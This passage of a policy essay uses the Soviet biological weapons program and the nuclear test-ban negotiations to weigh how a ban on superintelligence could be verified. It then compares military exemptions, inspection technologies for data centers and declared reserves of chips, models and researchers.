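President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program on November 25, 1969, and journalists from several countries watched the army destroy its germs and munitions. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets left it out of their text, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971.

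The Soviets feared that the Americans had only moved their program out of sight, into universities and private companies. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American germ warfare buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. Its leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, since inspectors can't tell from an empty building what is happening elsewhere. The president would face the same problem with an inspection of China's registered data centers.

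It is harder to establish what Soviet leaders knew. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, must have seen enough raw intelligence to know that the Americans had stopped, though they may not have told anyone else. The GRU often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money for new weapons. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists thought these briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. The official documents remain classified, so Zilinskas relies mostly on former scientists who were never present when leaders made the decisions.

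American intelligence had also encouraged the belief. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) described how Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the Americans, fed Moscow false information about an American weapons program, and asked whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever." The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, calling the deception "a horrendous mistake."

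It is uncertain how much damage the deception did. The Soviet program dates from the 1920s, so the deception cannot have started it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas make a narrower claim, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. They also think it may only have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held. But if false reports were reaching the GRU through one of its own generals, its leaders may have been less sure of the truth than Zilinskas supposes.

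Much of the evidence suggests that the belief was an excuse. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision to expand:

- an existing program that could argue for its own growth
- a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover
- scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering
- armed forces that were eager to copy any new Western technology
- a military analysis that found uses for germ weapons in a war with the United States or China
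- a good chance of keeping the program secret

American work on germ weapons is on this list mainly because Soviet scientists cited it to get funding. The most influential of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed he was the one who had persuaded the leadership. Many also thought the weapons were meant for use against China, in which case American compliance would not have mattered.

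Still, the belief may have influenced some Defense Ministry officials who thought that germ weapons were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, made partly because they lacked military usefulness, supported their view. But if the Americans had only pretended to give them up, the weapons were presumably worth having. Zilinskas thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program, probably used this argument to win over skeptical colleagues. If so, Smirnov was using the fear as an excuse, but it did change the minds of the officers he persuaded.

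Inspections might therefore have helped in two ways. They could have proved that the Americans had stopped, which would have weakened Smirnov's argument but would not have changed the minds of leaders who wanted the weapons for use against China. Those leaders were counting on secrecy, so the risk of exposure might have worried them more.

The United States had kept its word, while the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history. American intelligence about it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value," according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The program's full extent began to emerge only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) reports that even then the Soviet leadership debated how to keep up the cover story and rebuffed American and British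 protests. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. He promised to let Americans and Britons into the military laboratories, but the Defense Ministry kept them shut.

For 17 years, the United States complied while its rival cheated, the position the president fears, and it suffered no known harm. That is only partly encouraging, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, so a Soviet advantage in biological weapons did not allow Moscow to dominate it. In the terms used earlier, S was not far below C.

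### The nuclear test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Many American officials feared that the Soviets would sign it and then go on testing underground, where nobody could see or sample the fallout. Soviet leaders feared that Western inspectors would be spies.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects declassified documents on the talks, which began hopefully. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and within months American analysts announced that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated this difficulty. The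 Soviets disputed the new figures and were later proved right. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that no one noticed the error for several years.

Another American objection held up better. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the ban, argued in September 1958 that a country could cheat by muffling an underground test. Early the next year, a panel of scientists advising the White House considered ways to hide explosions. According to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, the panel thought the most promising way was to design the chamber around the bomb so that less of the shock reached distant instruments.

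The idea is to muffle the explosion by setting the bomb off in a large underground cavity. If rock is packed tightly around the bomb, the explosion crushes the rock and sends strong waves through the ground. In a cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Physicists at RAND calculated in 1959 that a big enough hole in salt would weaken the signal by a factor of 300 compared with an ordinary test in Nevada. A 20-kiloton bomb would then look like an explosion of about 67 tons, far below what the Geneva network could detect.

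The Cowboy experiments tested this with conventional charges of up to 2,000 pounds. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded that the theory was correct and that even a slightly undersized cavity would muffle most of the signal. It judged that a 20-kiloton test might escape detection in a cavity no larger than some that already existed. This was a bold extrapolation, since such a bomb is about 20,000 times as powerful as the largest charge tested. A cheating state would also have had to prepare the site unnoticed, and CIA director Allen Dulles was optimistic that intelligence could spot the digging.

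Much of the argument was about how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 visits a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The table shows what the visits under each side's figures would have achieved if inspectors had picked tremors at random and always recognized a bomb test when they visited its site.

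| Inspections a year | Who proposed or accepted them | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The usual American demand | 20% | 68% |
| 8–10 | The Kennedy administration, as enough to deter cheating | 8–10% | 35–42% |
| 5–6 | Kennedy, as a possible concession | 5–6% | 23–27% |
| 2–3 | Khrushchev, at the end of 1962 | 2–3% | 10–14% |

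Intelligence would have helped the inspectors choose where to inspect, so their chances were probably better than this. But no number of inspections would have caught a test so well muffled that no instrument recorded it. By the end, the two sides were arguing over whether to allow five inspections or three. On these figures, five would have given a 23 percent chance of catching a series of five tests, and three a 14 percent chance. That difference alone seems unlikely to have prevented the agreement.

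Both governments cared about what else inspectors would see. President Eisenhower hoped that a treaty would put "qualified observers" inside the closed Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position," so he had a strong motive to keep them out even if he planned no secret tests. Similarly, if China refuses to open its army base, that would be some evidence of cheating, but China may also want to hide how little it has.

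American officials also disagreed about what verification was for. In March 1959 Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, said that Eisenhower wanted only a "reasonable level of deterrence." This worried John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called it a new concept. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Under Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one, even if some cheating was possible. He was right to compare the two risks, and critics who asked only whether the Soviets could cheat ignored the risk of having no treaty.

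The pause in nuclear testing ended openly while the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about hidden tests. Under pressure from his military, Khrushchev resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In the summer of 1963, negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on August 5, prohibited tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side was confident that it could detect violations without inspectors on the other's soil.

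Kennedy still needed the Senate, and he could not get its approval if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, testified against the treaty. They worried that it would create "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard. They agreed to support it on four conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reprints and which became known as the safeguards:

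- an aggressive program of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty or national security required it
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter on September 10, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Some officers were not satisfied. According to Time, General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, told senators the treaty was not in the country's interest.

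The third safeguard is the closest precedent for a declared reserve program. The government took it seriously at first, and a State Department document describes plans to test components so that the country could return to atmospheric testing on short notice. But readiness was expensive, and underground testing proved so useful that atmospheric tests mattered less. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability." The United States never used the safeguard, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it.

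The treaty held, though not perfectly. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, but China and France refused to sign and continued. American and Soviet underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that the two governments avoided accusing each other in public. The treaty also did little to slow their arms race. An American defense official said in 1971 that without underground tests, the United States might have had systems only a fraction as effective as its new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles.

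The 1963 treaty was possible because it left out underground tests, which nobody could verify. Both sides could accept this because underground tests improved weapons that each already had. A ban on superintelligence that left out research on algorithms for the same reason would be riskier, because better algorithms would also make secret data centers harder to find.

### How far the cases can guide a ban on superintelligence

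In these cases, fear was a poor guide to what the rival was doing. The Americans feared a German bomb program that barely existed, and Soviet scientists constantly heard about American germ weapons that no longer existed. The Germans dismissed the real American bomb program, and Western intelligence knew little about the real Soviet germ program for most of the time it ran. Three famous cases cannot show how often governments fear programs that aren't there or miss ones that are. They do suggest that the president should be careful with his 5 percent, which could easily be too high or too low.

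He should also ask who gave him the estimate. Compton, Smirnov and Teller all warned about a rival's secret work, and each wanted his own country to continue work that the warning helped justify. They could still be right, as Teller was when he said a cheat could muffle a test, but somebody who does not stand to gain a program from the estimate should check it. The Air Force's mistake about earthquakes lasted for years because so few people were allowed to see the work.

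The cases are much less useful for deciding whether to comply. None involved a weapon that people thought would be both immediately decisive and dangerous to its owner. The atomic bomb came closest to being decisive, but the Allies were already at war with Germany and had no ban to break, so they gave up nothing like C by deciding to build it. They also expected to be able to control the bomb once they had it.

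Germ weapons endangered the states that developed them. In 1937 a Soviet researcher unknowingly caught plague in the laboratory and carried it to Moscow, where he and two other people died. The government moved the laboratory to an island rather than end the program. It could take that risk because an outbreak could be contained, but nobody can promise that a superintelligence could be.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may be a slightly more hopeful precedent. Fallout from nuclear tests harmed the countries that were testing as well as everyone else, and public alarm about it helped bring about the treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and could go on improving them through underground tests, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Under a ban on superintelligence, a president who feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage by cheating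 would think that complying meant trusting that rival with the country's survival.

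## Would a military exemption or a reserve program make a state safer?

A president who won't rely on Chinese honesty for the country's survival has four options: keep the ban and spend heavily on intelligence gathering, keep it and maintain a declared reserve program, insist that it exempt military and intelligence programs, or cheat.

| Policy | What it protects against | What China sees | How China will probably answer |
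|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance with strong intelligence | A Chinese program that spies or inspectors find in time | Closed American laboratories and a lot of American spying | It keeps the ban if it wanted one, and guards its other secrets more closely |
| Declared reserve | A slow restart if the ban fails | Chips and staff that could return to forbidden work | It keeps a similar reserve |
| Open exemption | Being overtaken, if the American program is fast enough | A lawful program with no visible limit | It uses its own exemption |
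| Secret cheating | Being overtaken, if the program works and stays hidden | Nothing, or a broken treaty | It carries on as before, or it races |

We can roughly compare these options using the earlier example of the president. He valued a kept ban at 10, advancing alone at 8, an open race at 4 and being overtaken at −100, and he saw a 5 percent chance that China was cheating. Suppose each country has a 60 percent chance of finding the other's secret program in time, and a discovery leads to an open race.

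| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Compliance, if nobody looks for a Chinese program | 4.5 |
| Compliance, with a 60% chance of finding one | 7.6 |
| Secret cheating, if China can't find the program | 7.8 |
| Secret cheating, if China has a 60% chance of finding it | 5.5 |
| An exemption that both countries use | 4 |

Cheating is the best option only if Chinese intelligence is very poor. The exemption is the worst option because it guarantees a race in order to avoid a 5 percent chance of something worse. It would beat compliance with good intelligence only if the chance of China leaving its own exemption unused were above 90 percent. Even if the loss from being overtaken were doubled, compliance with good intelligence would still be worth 5.6, more than the exemption. The value of a reserve depends on what the state keeps in it.

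### Armies in existing law and in draft bans

Existing AI rules exempt military uses. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company runs them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defense and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these respect international law.

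Neither is a good precedent for a ban. The AI Act protects people in Europe from harmful products, and exempting the French army's drones doesn't make a job applicant in Lyon less safe from a biased hiring program. A ban on superintelligence would protect each country from its rival's most powerful programs, and an army is one of the most likely places to find such a program.

Drafts of such bans cover the armed forces. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) prohibits "civilian or military" development above a computing limit called the Moratorium Threshold. The limits in the treaty by Scher and colleagues apply to training runs by governments as well as companies.

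The draft treaty would still let armies run existing models, train small ones, and research specialized systems that don't advance general abilities. They could also ask the treaty's technical body to approve a larger specialized model. The draft gives self-driving cars and medicine, not weapons, as examples of what the body might approve, and either the United States or China could veto the request.

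An army probably doesn't need an exemption to get software that recognizes tanks, but it would need one to train a large general-purpose model, which is the work its rival fears most.

### How an exemption defeats its purpose

China would be very unlikely to sign a ban that exempted only the Pentagon, so the United States would have to give up China's promise not to build superintelligence to keep the right to build it. The exempt laboratories would also probably grow, since an AI company with an army contract could continue work that its competitors are banned from doing.

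The exemption would also ruin much of the evidence he relies on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 governments are building superintelligence on military bases. A large cluster of AI chips on a base is a strong warning sign if the ban covers bases. But if bases are exempt, honest governments will put large clusters there too. If 720 of the other 900 do so, finding a cluster raises the chance that a government is building superintelligence from 10 percent to only 12 percent.

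A narrower exemption might forbid armies to build superintelligence but keep inspectors off their bases. A government that wanted to cheat could then do it on a base. Inspectors could still count chips as they went through the gate, but they couldn't tell whether 50,000 chips inside were analyzing satellite photographs or training a forbidden model.

### The case for keeping inspectors out

The best argument for an exemption is that inspections can themselves be dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which *The Manhattan Trap* discusses, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a tradeoff between transparency and security makes treaties rare, even though rivals should often prefer them to an expensive arms race. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help its enemy fight it. If even the least intrusive inspection that would prove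 compliance reveals too much, the two sides may prefer to keep arming.

Inspecting military AI is a serious problem because armies use the same kinds of chips for many purposes, so inspections could expose unrelated secrets. An inspector checking what a military data center was doing might learn which targets it was tracking, how well its cyberdefenses worked, or how little computing power the army had. Khrushchev feared that nuclear inspectors would discover a similar weakness.

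Scher and colleagues' draft requires approval for medium-sized training runs, which could also expose secrets because the developer must open its training data to the technical body's staff. If the Pentagon wanted to train a medium-sized model on intelligence reports, it would have to show those reports to an international body and get a Chinese official's signature. The draft requires supervision and a log of who saw what, and it bars inspectors from taking data away. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement suggests that staff could read the data in person at a secure facility. But people can remember what they read, and the conference version of the draft lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

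In the president's example, a kept ban is worth six units more than an open race, so both sides would be better off accepting inspections than racing if each lost secrets worth less than six units. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue, without numbers, that states should accept a fairly high risk of exposure because a treaty on superintelligence is so valuable.

That argument is persuasive for most secrets but not all. If inspectors could learn how to disable China's nuclear forces, the inspections would create the vulnerability that the ban was supposed to prevent. China would have good reason to keep inspectors out of the computers that control those forces, even if it had no secret AI program.

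### Is superintelligence easy to tell from other AI?

In a later paper that Katzke and Futerman also use, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is widespread, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets.

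AI in general does badly on both counts, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on all military AI to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the largest data centers, and because no army or economy depends on superintelligence, which nobody has yet. They suggest that states keep the computers that run military AI away from the clusters that could train a superintelligence, so that inspectors can examine the clusters without seeing the army's work.

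Katzke and Futerman's argument works well for a project with 100,000 chips in a new building, but less well for a hidden program that uses old chips or is spread over many sites. They concede in a footnote that dispersed training or much better algorithms could make control harder. Their argument also doesn't help the case for an exemption, because a superintelligence project could look just like an exempt army laboratory that trains large models, even if it looks very different from a hospital's AI.

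Separating the computers is still a good idea, and it would make inspections simpler. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties, compare AI with the nerve gas sarin in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to find out whether it is there. A cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether its use is dangerous.

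If China moved its large clusters off sensitive bases and into declared data centers, inspectors on the bases would only have to check that no large cluster was there. Today's AI chips are recognizable by their large high-bandwidth memory, according to Scher and colleagues, so inspectors might need to open some cabinets but not read any files. The army could connect to its AI at the declared site, but it would dislike depending on that connection in a war and might insist on keeping some chips at the base.

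### Checking a base without learning its secrets

Arms control already has ways to limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. These measures suit a search for chemicals, but inspectors who suspect an illegal training run need to know what the computers had been doing.

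Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles and x-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the factories. This worked because missiles are too large to carry out unnoticed. A trained AI model fits on a few small drives or can be sent out by cable, so inspectors watching the exits could miss it.

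Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed something like the Votkinsk gate for data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data is.
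2. It overwrites the unused parts of each message and evens out the timing, since the owner could hide information in either.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable, so the owner can watch the same signal and make sure that no secrets leave with the hashes.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and demand the original data. The owner sends it to a sealed facility, which checks the work without showing anyone the data.

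Neither government has to trust a chip that the other made. This is an advantage because a spy agency could hide a flaw in a chip where no known test would reliably find it.

The design suits an army base less well than a company that answers customers' questions over the internet. The device would catch the results of forbidden work as they left by cable, but it wouldn't stop the work. An army could train a model and use it in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues also leave it to others to work out how to guard the building, rerun the work, and find undeclared sites.

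Aarne and Petrie propose attaching processors to AI chips to monitor the work inside the building. They suggest that a military data center could have no outside connection and release only a short, verifiable statement that it had complied. The president would learn that the Chinese base had run no forbidden training, but not what it had run instead.

Both governments would have to trust those processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from both sides could design them together, or that each device could contain one processor from each side and lock itself if the two disagreed. They also suggest having inspectors take apart about one in a thousand finished devices. If, during production, China had altered all 5,000 devices meant for its base, the inspectors would have a more than 99 percent chance of sampling at least one of them. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be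 about 10 percent.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the gate | Thirteen years of practice at missile factories | A way to stop people carrying out data |
| Cameras and seals | More than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at the world's nuclear sites | Evidence of what a chip is computing |
| Slow cables between chips, which allow a model to run but hinder training | Ordinary network equipment | Assurance that new training methods won't get around them |
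| Hashes of a data center's traffic | A written design | A working device and a way to check the data behind the hashes |
| A reporting processor on every chip | Commercial security chips and some open-source parts | A complete device that both governments trust |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. Security features inside chips will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for features that could withstand a government cheating in secret, and as of late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. If the ban began tomorrow, inspectors at a sensitive base would have to rely on cameras, slow cables and direct observation, and some chips would have to stay off.

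### What belongs in a reserve

A reserve helps its owner resume work sooner after discovering a rival's program. Suppose a secret Chinese program needs a year to get decisively ahead, and American developers need two months to restart. American intelligence then has ten months to find the program. If the chance of discovery is a steady 60 percent per year, the chance of finding it in time is 53 percent. A reserve that let work resume at once would raise that chance to 60 percent, and the value of compliance in the president's example would rise from 7.3 to 7.6.

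That gain would disappear if the American reserve alarmed China enough to raise China's chance of cheating even slightly, from 5 to 5.7 percent.

China would probably keep a reserve too, which could speed up a secret program. If it saved that program four months, American intelligence would have eight months to find it, even if the United States could restart instantly, and the chance of finding it in time would fall to 46 percent. A good reserve therefore greatly speeds up an open restart while doing very little to speed up a secret one.

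**Idle chips** can meet this test if inspectors watch them. Scher and colleagues' draft requires chips to stay off when nobody can verify their use, and those chips are already a kind of reserve. The president could order his engineers to switch them back on, but Chinese inspectors would know at once, and China could switch on its own. The two reserves would have to be similar in size, or the country with more chips would have an incentive to start an open race.

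A hidden stock of chips fails the test completely, because it is what a secret program needs. The draft tries to stop governments from building such a stock out of chips they claim are scrap. It counts every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

Chips also age, typically within a few years, so a lasting reserve needs factories to replace them. Scher and colleagues worry more about factories than about chips, since a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave. Their draft requires both powers to approve every transfer of chip-making equipment.

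Another proposal is to lock the chips, using kill switches like those in Plan A or licenses that several countries would have to renew. Such locks would reassure China, but if China cheated, it could refuse to unlock the chips, making the American reserve useless in the one case the president keeps it for. A seal that reports when someone breaks it would suit the president better, because he could use the chips without China's permission, though China would know.

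Stored models are the most worrying part of a reserve because they save far more time for a secret program than for an open one. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each by 2025. At the speed the draft's researchers assume, training such a model from scratch would take about four months at a secret site with 1,000 H100s, but little more than a day for a national program restarting openly with 100,000. Keeping a copy of the finished model would save either program that time. For a model that took ten times as much computing, the secret program would save more than three years.

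Banning stored models wouldn't solve this, because nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy, and many developers have published their models. The draft therefore limits further training of old models instead of banning their storage. Storage matters most for the strongest unpublished models, and the president should assume that China has kept copies of its own, whether or not it declares them.

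**Safety research** keeps together the people who would have to restart AI development, and there may be few of them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who ran Amazon's research on artificial general intelligence, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. If the ban sent them all into other careers, an open restart could take far longer than two months.

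After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet nuclear researchers to do peaceful work, partly to keep them from helping other countries build bombs. Scher and colleagues see it as a model for AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a ban. Their draft also lets the United States and China place auditors inside high-risk organizations, so China could see what the American safety laboratories were doing.

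Some of that work would still alarm China. Researchers learn how to control powerful AI partly by experimenting on it, and the draft allows the technical body to approve safety work above the normal training limit. A laboratory with that permission would have the staff, the chips and a lawful reason to train a large model. To alarm China as little as possible, the president should keep the researchers in reserve but have them study existing models, with Chinese auditors in the building.

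### What declaring a reserve changes

If the president tells China about his reserve, China can count it, match it and notice when it changes. A secret reserve can't reassure anyone, and if Chinese spies find it, they can't tell it from the beginnings of a superintelligence program. But a declaration without inspections is weak evidence of good intentions, because a government that planned to cheat would also be willing to declare part of what it had.

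Allowing declared reserves can also make the discovery of hidden chips stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose that 100 governments in 1,000 hide chips in order to cheat, and that 270 of the other 900 are nervous and hide some as insurance. If intelligence officers find hidden chips, there is only a 27 percent chance that the government is cheating. Now suppose the ban allows inspected reserves, and 240 of the nervous governments declare theirs. Only 30 honest governments still hide chips, so the chance rises to 77 percent. The president would have much better grounds for acting on what his spies found, and a Chinese leader who only wanted insurance would have a lawful way to get it.

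Declaring a reserve has a military disadvantage because the rival learns what to attack. If China decided to break out, it might first try to destroy the American chips or the power lines supplying them. The president could spread the reserve over several sites to make this harder, but inspectors would then have more places to watch. The draft requires governments to keep their large clusters in few enough places for inspectors to monitor, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that other countries could disable the clusters more easily.

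The draft's withdrawal rules limit what any reserve can do, because a departing government has to give up its large clusters, including idle ones. The president could use his reserve only if the ban collapsed or he was willing to break it. A ban could instead let a state reopen its reserve when inspectors confirm that another member has cheated. That would make the threat to restart more credible, but one confirmed violation could then lawfully begin the race the ban was supposed to prevent.
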